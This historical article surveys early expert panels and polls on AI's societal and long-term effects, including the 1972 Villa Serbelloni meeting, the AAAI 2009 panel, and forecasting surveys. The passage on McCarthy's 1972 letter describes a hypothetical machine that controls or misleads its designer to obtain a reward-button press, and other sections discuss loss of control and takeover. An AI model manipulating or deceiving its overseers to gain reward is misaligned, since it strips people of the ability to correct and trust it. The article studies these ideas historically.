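# Early expert panels on the societal and long-term implications of artificial intelligence

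## What were these panels, and what were they asked?

Expert panels on the societal and long-term implications of artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings where researchers try to work out how their field might affect everyone else. An early one took place in June 1972, when ten men, most of them computer scientists, spent five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. Another came in 2008–09, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Both groups discussed fairly ordinary consequences of computing and, more unusually, whether people might one day lose control of the machines they build.

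Many British researchers of the 1970s called their subject "machine intelligence". Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the 1972 meeting from archives and found that the participants used the phrase interchangeably with AI, to mean machines with intelligence comparable to a human's. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs' interim report, used the phrase more loosely. They described it as computational procedures for automated sensing, learning, reasoning and decision making, which would include software such as spam filters. The 2009 panel therefore had to consider software already in daily use as well as the machines discussed in 1972, which nobody had built.

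An expert panel is a group of specialists convened to assess a question together, usually in a report. The convener normally sets terms of reference, which state in writing what the panel is to examine and deliver. Eric Horvitz, the computer scientist who commissioned the AAAI panel as the society's president, later planned a hundred-year series of such studies at Stanford University, and his plan follows the usual pattern. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee that recruits a study panel and may narrow its task with terms of reference. The panel works for a year and then delivers "assessments and recommendations" in a final report and a public presentation.

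A panel can only assess and recommend. It lacks a regulator's legal power to fine a company or forbid a product, and it cannot bind even its own members, so a researcher who signs its report can carry on working as before. The report has an effect only if funders, governments or colleagues decide to act on it.

A survey combines answers that people gave separately, so nobody has to defend an answer to a colleague who disagrees, and the average may be a view that no respondent holds. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who organised the 1972 meeting, also used a survey. According to Powell, he gave the participants copies of a questionnaire for the first and last days, and later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. A Delphi study is between a survey and a panel, since the experts answer in rounds, see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own.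 In a public debate, speakers defend opposing positions before an audience and are not expected to agree on a text. Panel members usually do have to agree on one, which can shift the wording towards what the most cautious member is willing to sign.

### The meetings, and three called Asilomar

The details of the first two meetings in the table below come from Powell's archival work. The two symposia appear in a footnote in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument that machines could rapidly outgrow human intelligence. The last row is based on AAAI's own page about its panel and the interim report.

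| Date | Place | Convener | Written output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 June 1972 | Villa Serbelloni, Bellagio, Italy | Donald Michie, with Rockefeller Foundation funding | Signed joint conclusion; unpublished outline by Cordell Green |
| 20–23 August 1973 | Stanford, California | International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence | Conference paper on a Delphi study of AI's impact on society |
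| February 1975 | Asilomar, California | Molecular biologists | Report on recombinant DNA research |
| 1999 | Indiana University | Douglas Hofstadter | No joint report known |
| 2000 | Stanford University | Douglas Hofstadter | No joint report known |
| 21–22 February 2009 | Asilomar, California | AAAI; chairs Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman | Interim report, August 2009 |

Only the 1972 and 2009 meetings were expert panels on AI in the full sense. The 1973 event was a research conference where four authors presented their forecasting study alongside technical papers. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, ran symposia on the prospect of superintelligent machines. The biologists who met in 1975 discussed recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, rather than computers.

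The AAAI panel's members talked by email and phone for several months before their weekend meeting. Six of them presented highlights at a public session in Pasadena on 15 July, listed in the programme of that summer's main international AI conference (IJCAI, 2009). The interim report was also published as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a chapter in a Springer volume. Later authors often cite that chapter, so readers may date the panel's views to 2012 instead of 2009. AAAI's 2025 presidential panel, on the future of AI research, was a separate exercise.

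The name "Asilomar" is even more confusing, because people use it for three different meetings held at the conference centre of that name in Pacific Grove, on the California coast. The biologists met there in 1975 to set terms for resuming their experiments, and the AAAI panel met there in 2009. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference there on beneficial AI and published the Asilomar AI Principles. The overlap between the first two was partly deliberate. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they picked the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place" for reflection, but also for its symbolism. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman went further, describing the 2009 meeting as modelled on the 1975 one.

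### What people already feared

The worry is older than any of the panels. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should feel "greatly humbled" by a machine that outthought them, even if they could keep it subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. Two later writers developed this worry into quite different arguments.

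Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that plays checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

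The programmer of such a machine no longer follows how it arrives at its moves, and it may also run faster than anyone can watch. Wiener argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because a person also has to know in time that it needs stopping. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he gets no signal of his body's position. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. If generals let a machine learn from war games whose scoring does not match what their country wants, it may find a policy that wins on points and destroys the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not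 merely a colorful imitation of it".

None of this requires a machine smarter than a person. Wiener thought the danger was real even though he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, started at the other end, with machines that are cleverer than anyone. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already held that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The version that everybody cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step, it runs like this:

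1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would then rise very fast and leave human intelligence far behind.

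Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for this process, in which machines design better machines, so machine intelligence rises very fast. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation ends there, omitting an important condition that Gizmodo includes, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was not simply a warning.

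Chalmers tightened Good's argument by separating three levels: AI that at least matches an average human, AI+ that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He then argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. The last step contains nearly all of Good's contribution, and its weak point is that "better" does not imply "much better, soon". If each generation of machines improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, intelligence grows without limit. But if the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it could.

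*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) supports this objection with evidence that good ideas tend to get harder to find in other kinds of research. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won more than forty approvals from the US regulator per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also points out that an "explosion" implies very fast growth. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty. He concludes that defenders of the hypothesis have yet to justify the growth rates they assume, which leaves open whether such growth could happen.

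"Singularity" is a looser term, for a supposed point after which machine intelligence makes the future radically different or unpredictable. Chalmers traces it to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled having with John von Neumann, about technological progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the modern term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular with a book in 2005. Some writers mean only very rapid change. Others mean something close to the mathematical sense, where a quantity goes to infinity. If human-level machines do the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would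 presumably stop this at some point, as Chalmers accepts. He uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not any quantity goes to infinity.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems they built. It can happen without an intelligence explosion, as it does for a while in Wiener's bottle factory, and Good's proviso allows that people might keep control during one. Horvitz's plan for the Stanford studies mentions both a slow, insidious route to uncontrollable machines and a fast one.

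### Near-term and long-term effects

The same plan also covers more everyday concerns. Automated systems may take over skilled jobs. They may also threaten privacy by inferring a person's health, location or intentions from data, even when each piece of data looks harmless. Courts have to decide who is liable when an autonomous system causes damage that nobody foresaw, and armies have to decide how much of the targeting to leave to a weapon. Horvitz also counted delay as a harm, because hospitals that are slow to adopt useful methods lose patients they could have saved. He expected such missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised about AI.

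People in the field call these near-term effects and contrast them with long-term ones, meaning machines that match or exceed human beings and the possible loss of control over them. The distinction is mostly about capability rather than dates. Near-term effects follow from existing systems or plausible extensions of them, whereas long-term effects depend on abilities that no system had when the panels met. The two categories overlap. Wiener's war machine needed only the learning methods of 1960, yet it put national survival at risk. Horvitz thought that techniques for specifying and checking the safe behaviour of autonomous systems would also be relevant to the fear of losing control.

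### The questions

Michie's first plan for Villa Serbelloni, in April 1971, covered only threats: lost jobs, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. The terms of reference were broader by the time of the meeting. According to Powell, the group was asked to identify relevant categories of complex information systems and to discuss both good and bad applications.

AAAI gave its panel a longer brief, which was to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. It also asked the panel to consider what people might do in advance, such as writing guidelines for research or policies that constrain how autonomous systems behave. Before the panel had reported, AAAI announced that the report would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties"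 about the long-term future, wording that presupposed some of the worry was mistaken.

Michie chose Good's 1965 paper as one of the texts for Villa Serbelloni, and AAAI named Good and Vinge in its brief. Neither included Wiener's article. This probably shaped the discussions, because an expert who thinks ultraintelligent machines are remote can leave Good's question to a later decade, whereas Wiener's factory owner already had trouble with the machines of 1960.

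## What did the researchers at Villa Serbelloni conclude in 1972?

The ten men at Villa Serbelloni listed several ways in which machine intelligence could harm people, including some that would leave nobody in control. Yet they signed a joint conclusion that the technology needed more time to develop, and they committed to no further work on the question. Powell attributes this caution partly to worries about funding and partly to the researchers' faith that AI would help solve the problems it caused. Letters from the time support her point about faith more strongly than her point about funding.

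### How the conference came about

Donald Michie was a geneticist before he turned to computers. By 1972 he directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, which he had founded five years earlier with the experimental psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. In August 1970 he first approached the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that runs the villa's conference centre, and they corresponded for almost two years.

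Michie had written nothing substantial about the social effects of his field, so he made his case with a paper by Gregory, *Social Implications of Intelligent Machines* (1971), which he sent to the foundation and the experts it consulted. One of those experts, Jacob Bronowski, then at the Salk Institute, replied that a conference on the same theme and of the same standard certainly deserved support.

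Gregory's paper was broader than the conference. He pointed out that psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence, so the effects of an intelligent machine would depend heavily on what its intelligence consisted of. To avoid the worst effects, he suggested making machine intelligence substantially different from human intelligence. He also reviewed earlier fears about clocks, steam engines and petrol engines, and concluded that important effects often start where nobody is watching. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people then fell ill. He imagined a machine acting as a judge, and argued that measuring the outcomes of its rulings could not settle whether people should accept it, because that was a moral question.

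Gregory had left Edinburgh for Bristol by then and did not travel to Italy, so nobody was there to defend his argument in person.

Michie originally wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell considers the change significant because "responsibility" is about what researchers ought to do, whereas "implications" is about predicting what will happen, which leaves room for good news. She is probably right about the effect, but the reason for the change may have been innocent, since the new title is very close to that of Gregory's paper, which the foundation's advisers were already reading in June 1971.

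The reading list was narrow too. Apart from Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, Michie chose an article by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on philosophical problems in AI, and a response by Cordell Green about a method for building question-answering programs. According to Powell, neither mentions social implications. The exception was a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society ended by relying on computer scientists to protect everyone from harm, yet the group Michie was about to bring together consisted almost entirely of computer scientists.

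### The ten participants

Five of the ten worked at universities: Michie at Edinburgh, Peter Landin at Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson at Syracuse, and McCarthy and Green at Stanford. Four worked in industry: Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM, and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor" to give a non-expert's view.

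Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT. McCarthy had taught there, but according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks he left for Stanford in the early 1960s, and he wrote to Michie about the conference from Stanford's computer science department. Michie also invited Seymour Papert from MIT, but Papert could not come, so no one at the villa was working at MIT.

Michie thought he had assembled a varied group, and its members did bring a range of government experience. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, Green had experience with the US Defense Department, and Ito had worked with Japan's trade ministry. But William Olson, the centre's director, wrote that what the group "badly needed in addition to computerologists was social anthropologists ...".

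Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist who worked at Strathclyde University, was also at the villa. Her husband, Donald Michie, insisted to the foundation that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson gave in, but he still grouped her with the other participants' wives as "non-conferees". She had no place on the panel, and Green left her out of his write-up, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

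Olson's complaint matters because the group went on to consider Michie's questionnaire, which asked when machines would match adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether they would make human intellectual life wither or flourish. It also asked whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". Computer scientists are comfortable with such questions because the answers can be plotted on a graph. A philosopher might have asked who had the right to take the risk, but Gregory was in Bristol and nobody else had the job of asking.

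### Green's outline

Powell found Green's outline of the discussion among Michie's papers in the British Library. The dangers in it include these:

- People lose freedom because they hand decisions over to machines.
- People lose control because they cannot understand complex systems.
- Autonomous networks that run a city disregard human values.
- Political megalomaniacs use machine intelligence to help them.
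- A democracy becomes tyrannical because it has better techniques for detecting, persuading and coercing people.
- Countries engage in cut-throat competition over machine intelligence.

With the megalomaniac and the coercive democracy, unlike the city network, the machine may be working perfectly, and the problem is what its owner wants.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), a *Nature* article based on lectures Michie gave in November 1972, explained how people might lose control of a city. Engineers already had industrial control systems and programs that looked up data. Through ordinary improvements in computing, they would go on to build networks for telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and connect these to each other. Later, they would probably add the ability to plan and make decisions, which researchers would have developed for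 something else, such as robots in space or under the sea. The inhabitants could then find that they depended on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled.

This story is much closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because no one in it builds a machine more intelligent than a person.

Michie's suggested remedies included auditing computer programs, writing programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems, and researching "program-understanding programs", which would examine other programs so that people could follow what they did. This last idea is sensible, but a program that could make sense of a whole city's computers would itself be complicated, and people would need some reason to trust its explanations. Green's outline went further, with proposals that computers filter information and check new policies.

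To guard against megalomaniacs, the group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases, an idea Powell credits to Bobrow. Green noted that someone could identify the critical links in society and monitor those. Such measures might stop a private conspirator, but they would also give the state more power to watch people, which was the danger in the coercive democracy. Powell reports no remedy for international competition, and she found that the participants largely refused to consider whether any of these dangers was a reason to limit their research.

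The outline lists roughly as many benefits as risks. Green expected machine intelligence to enlarge the mental life of ordinary citizens, to assist artists, composers and writers, and to make a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science. In *Nature*, Michie added that automated factories might bring back one-off goods like those craftsmen used to make, and that hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writings. The group could not agree on whether people would merge with intelligent computer systems into "mixed societies", and Green recorded this possibility as controversial rather than as a risk or a benefit.

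Michie's published version was milder than the private one. In *Nature*, he described city dwellers who depend on systems they cannot understand, but he did not mention megalomaniacs, coercion or competition between countries.

### What they signed

In their signed conclusion, which they shared with the Rockefeller Foundation, the participants said that computer science and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences". They also said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

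Powell considers this contradictory, but it need not be if the group was distinguishing ordinary computing, which was already changing society, from machine intelligence, which barely existed. In that case, though, they had no reason to postpone action on ordinary computing, and they didn't recommend any there either.

Several people had doubts about the timing. Balfour told Michie that he was not sure "the time is yet right" for such an exercise, and Olson noticed similar worries in the group. Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous, because the same people had just spent five days making predictions and listing dangers. This seems too harsh, since naming a danger takes less knowledge than choosing a remedy, and a person can honestly name dangers while putting off the choice of remedies. Showing bad faith would require evidence that the participants privately thought the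 time for action had come, and a record of at least McCarthy's private view has survived.

### McCarthy's letter

On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting, McCarthy wrote to Michie to explain the position he would take there. Powell cites the letter, which has eleven numbered points, as McCarthy's planned speech.

McCarthy began by claiming that it was probably possible to make computer programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He didn't know how long this would take. Researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and had most likely not identified the fundamental problems, so it might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He thought it could happen in five years, by 1977, or take five hundred.

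McCarthy then discussed some science fiction ideas he thought unlikely, including that robots and people would live together as equal partners. He pointed out that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon be much more intelligent, because the next generation of computers would be better. This is simpler than Good's argument, since the machine only needs new hardware and does not need to design anything.

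Another concern was that robots would come to want freedom or power. Human motivation is complex, and McCarthy thought that a computer would have it only if somebody deliberately programmed it in. He thought it would be easier and better to build machines that advise people on how to achieve their goals subject to constraints, and let people decide whether to follow the advice. He believed that people could devise adequate safeguards to ensure they understood the consequences before acting on the advice, and he expected AI to make the consequences of different policies much clearer than they were in 1972.

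He found the effect on human motivation hardest to predict. People might one day have full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether there would always be more to discover, and whether people would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

McCarthy qualified this optimism by adding that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He advocated working out what intelligence is and then programming computers accordingly, which he also thought was the approach most likely to succeed. The alternative was a system that improves itself in ways humans do not understand, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions. He imagined a machine programmed to get its designer to press a button that rewards it. The machine could do this by giving the designer what he wants or by controlling him, and controlling him might be easier. The only reassurance McCarthy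 offered was that existing efforts of this kind were too primitive to be dangerous.

The example poses a problem for what McCarthy had said about power. The machine has no human-like desire to dominate, and no one has programmed one into it. It controls its designer because that is a good way to get the button pressed. So even if McCarthy was right that machines would lack human motives, people could still lose control of them. He seems to have regarded this problem as a fault of one research method, and he expected his own method to win.

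He next argued that policy on human-level AI could wait, for two reasons. By the time people understood enough to build such a machine, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies. And once they had the machine, one of the first things to ask it would be what those consequences were.

The argument from understanding depends on people understanding the machine before they build it. They would with McCarthy's preferred method, but not with the self-improving system, which by his own description gets better without anyone knowing how. People couldn't rely on the machine's advice either, because a system that would manipulate its designer for a reward might also mislead him. And if human-level AI could arrive within five years and become much more intelligent with the next computer, people might have very little time between learning enough to write a policy and needing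 one.

McCarthy also considered the objection that perhaps scientists should make their discoveries without AI, since mountaineers do not count a helicopter landing as reaching the summit. He replied that if science was going to become a game, it should happen later rather than sooner, because humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up a method that might help.

McCarthy said little about systems based on existing knowledge. He thought they were not qualitatively different from other improvements in productivity and would matter less than the home console and the information systems connected to it. Michie's city network would presumably have been based on existing knowledge, at least in its early stages, so the two men disagreed about where to look for trouble as well as when to act. McCarthy ended by doubting whether the conference would be useful, writing, "We may just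 waste each other's time."

That ending may explain a mistake in a later book. In *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that some researchers met on Lake Como, but that McCarthy refused to join them because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell says McCarthy did attend, as an expert speaker. Her source is the Rockefeller Foundation's document on the conference, which is better evidence than a remark made more than forty years later. The letter also supports her account, since in it McCarthy complained about the meeting while explaining what he planned to say there. Over the years, someone may have mistaken his reluctance for a refusal.

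The same passage in Boden's book is Powell's source for McCarthy's claim that it was "too early to speculate". The phrase is not in the letter and does not describe it well, because McCarthy speculated freely there, about reward buttons and the galaxy among other things, and wanted to postpone only policy. He was not being disingenuous either. He told the organiser in private, weeks before anyone signed anything, that policy could wait, and gave reasons that are not very good but that he appears to have believed.

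### The Lighthill review

Powell attributes McCarthy's caution to confidence in the technology rather than worry about money, and the letter supports her. Her argument about funding is about Michie.

The Science Research Council funded most scientific research at British universities. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to review the field. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* described the purpose as helping the council decide on funding requests. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was concerned about costs. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days' work.

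The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divided the field into three categories, A, B and C. A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought that both had clear aims and had made respectable progress. B stood for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots", where robots meant devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Researchers justified this work by what it might contribute to automation and brain science, but Lighthill reported a widespread feeling that it had been the most disappointing of the three. Michie's group at Edinburgh built robots, and Powell says that Lighthill singled out Michie's research for criticism and that Michie's funding suffered.

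She argues that this affected the conference, and her evidence is that Michie widened its scope from threats alone to include benefits. A scientist whose grants are at risk has an obvious reason to talk about benefits. The review was certainly well known among the participants. Lighthill listed Green, McCarthy, Michie and Robinson among the people whose work or comments he drew on, and Landin was on an earlier list of outside experts.

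The dates give less support to Powell's claim that when Michie set the final agenda, he knew the report would soon move money away from his work. Flowers wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971, and Lighthill wrote to Michie on 16 February 1972. Five days later Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". He also tried to introduce Lighthill to American researchers. This suggests that Michie hoped to influence the verdict and did not yet know what it was. Lighthill's text is dated July 1972, a month after the conference, and Michie's response, "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'", is from August. Michie may still have known, because Lighthill and Flowers were exchanging letters in March and April and he had informal sources. One of them sent him thirty-five pages of Flowers's submission to the council, though not necessarily before June.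 The letters show only that he knew about the review and was anxious about it.

The signed conclusion is even harder to explain by fear for grants. Seven of the ten participants worked in the United States or Japan, and an eighth worked for a bank. Only Michie and Landin were at British universities, where the council's decisions could hurt them directly. Powell mentions that American governments were also cutting back on basic research, but no letter from any of the American participants connects those cuts to what they signed. If fear for their grants had made people want to drop the subject, Michie should have been the first to drop it, because he had the most to fear from Lighthill, but he was the one who most wanted to carry on.

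Powell states in the summary of her article that threats to funding were one of the motives. She is more careful in the body, where she writes that the Lighthill report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities and that further research will have to show how funding and optimism interacted for each participant.

Her explanation probably fits Michie's article in *Nature* better than it fits the meeting. The article came out in February 1973, six months after he wrote his response to Lighthill, while the two were arguing in public. It would have been a bad time to tell its readers, some of whom might be judging his next application, that his research could help a tyrant. That June he debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, with Gregory and McCarthy also taking part, and the BBC filmed it.

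### Michie tries again

Michie never accepted that the subject could wait. In *Nature* he described the outline from Villa Serbelloni as an early stage of a study that would take several years. In 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, in which he would consult the same working party and further experts on education and politics. He admitted that the group had treated those topics only "superficially" in Italy. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others.

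Michie then tried to hold a second conference, at Spetsai in Greece. He planned it for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants. He invited quite different guests from those of 1972, including Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford and was his choice to write a book on the subject, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. Michie called such people "broadening influences", and he separated the Spetsai meeting from the regular workshop on machine intelligence to accommodate them. He was at last doing what Olson had recommended, though Powell thinks he was partly making the best of his colleagues' lack of interest.

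Politics may have contributed too. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist all his life, and had written about science for the *Daily Worker*. By the mid-1970s he was writing about the social implications of AI mostly to Balfour, a banker. In 1977 he raised them at a workshop in Leningrad, and wrote to Balfour about the importance of East–West collaboration on "neutral soil". Sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh with a part on the social aspects of AI, for which the only preliminary reading was the Delphi study from the 1973 Stanford conference.

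## What did AI researchers say when polled and convened between 1972 and 1986?

In 1972 Donald Michie asked several dozen AI researchers about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The organisers of later meetings asked mostly about more immediate issues, such as jobs and programs that gave expert advice. In 1983 an Austrian researcher invited colleagues from both sides of the Cold War to discuss the impact of AI, and his list of questions did not include takeover.

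### Michie's poll

The poll's 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says the published account does not make clear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He apparently did, since Powell found that he gave these scientists the questions he had already used at Villa Serbelloni.

Michie reported the results in *Nature* in February 1973. A graph showed how many years the respondents expected to wait for a computing system with adult human intelligence, significant industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain, and contributions from the study of the brain to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts, respondents were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for a system with adult human intelligence.

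Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median at fifty years, or 2022. She counted 63 respondents, perhaps because four of the 67 left this question blank. The question seems to have had only five possible answers, so a person who expected to wait thirty-five years had to choose between twenty and fifty.

These answers do not fit early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Grace pointed out that the median forecast was further off than in almost all later surveys, where thirty to forty years was typical. The reputation may come from a few people who spoke in public. The collection of forecasts she used for comparison had only eleven others from before 1980, and it consisted of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than questionnaire answers. Her comparison with later surveys has a gap, though, because the next survey listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline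 Surveys* dates from 2005.

Michie sounded more hopeful than his respondents, but about a smaller achievement. He listed seven abilities a program would need before he would call it a working model of intelligence, including making plans, recovering from mistakes and learning from past failures. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back scored well on only one of them, because its programmers had provided for every likely situation in advance. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He wrote that complete working models "at the most primitive level" seemed not very far off. He said he had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and he presented the poll instead of his own estimate of how long it would take to progress from there to near-human performance.

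He reported the answers about takeover in one sentence, without drawing a conclusion. That sentence begins with the respondents who called the risk "negligible", which makes it easy to miss that they were only about half of those who replied. Most of the others chose "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". Yet most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. These answers are compatible, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a very bad one.

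It is hard to know how far to trust the result, because Michie did not explain how he chose the 67, how many people he approached or how many answered each question. His fractions for takeover apply only to "those replying" to that question. If sixty people replied, about thirty saw a substantial risk or worse, but if only twenty replied, about ten did, and the other forty-seven may have skipped the question because they thought it was silly or had no idea. Michie also did not report whether the people who expected human-level machines within twenty years were the ones who worried. If the three answers he mentioned were the only ones available, respondents could not say that the risk was small but worth some effort to reduce.

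### The Delphi study of 1973

Michie published a single round of answers, whereas a Delphi study has at least two. In a Delphi study, the experts answer anonymously and do not meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method because the most talkative person in a meeting often sways the others, whether or not that person knows the most, and everyone feels some pressure to compromise.

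Suppose an organiser asks five experts how many years it will take before a machine can drive a taxi across a city:

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 25 |
| E | 60 | 40 |

After the first round, the organiser tells everyone that the median is 20 years and passes on the experts' reasons without their names. Expert A reads that cameras fail in heavy rain and raises his estimate. Expert E reads that the taxi could keep to streets mapped beforehand and lowers hers. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 55 years to 28, while the median stays at 20.

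The group now agrees more closely, but its forecast hasn't changed. A and E may have moved because the reasons were good or because they disliked being the odd ones out, and the figures would look the same either way. If all five share a false belief about taxis, further rounds will probably not correct it.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, used this method on their own field. Two of the four worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and two at the nearby Stanford Research Institute. They divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might produce. They asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and whether its applications and implications were possible and desirable. Their abstract gives no panel size, dates or ratings.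 In it, they describe machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

Asking about products was better than asking about "adult human level", because people can usually agree on whether a product is on sale. Asking for separate dates for the prototype and the commercial version was also sensible, since a machine can work in a laboratory long before anyone can afford it.

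The ratings of desirability are harder to interpret. An AI researcher may know better than most people when a machine could hear court cases, but as Richard Gregory had argued two years earlier, whether people should accept its rulings is a moral question. Agreement among AI experts on that question does not show that a defendant would agree with them.

The paper includes a table that, according to AI Impacts, appears to come from Michie's poll. Grace found that a later collection of AI forecasts listed the table as a separate survey, apparently by accident. The paper and Michie's poll therefore provide only one set of answers from 1972 about human-level machines.

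### Kling and the Stanford conference

Firschein and colleagues presented their study at Stanford in August 1973. In IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1973), it appears in a session called "Applications and Implications of A.I." The other papers in the session were two on chemistry, one on chess and one on computer-aided teaching. The organisers also scheduled a public evening discussion of how much of human intelligence computers could and should equal or exceed. Joseph Weizenbaum, whose article Michie had chosen for Villa Serbelloni, was due to speak.

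Rob Kling, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, responded that October in a newsletter for AI researchers. In *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (Kling, 1973), he noted the Delphi paper and three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI, and called them a "timely burst of attention".

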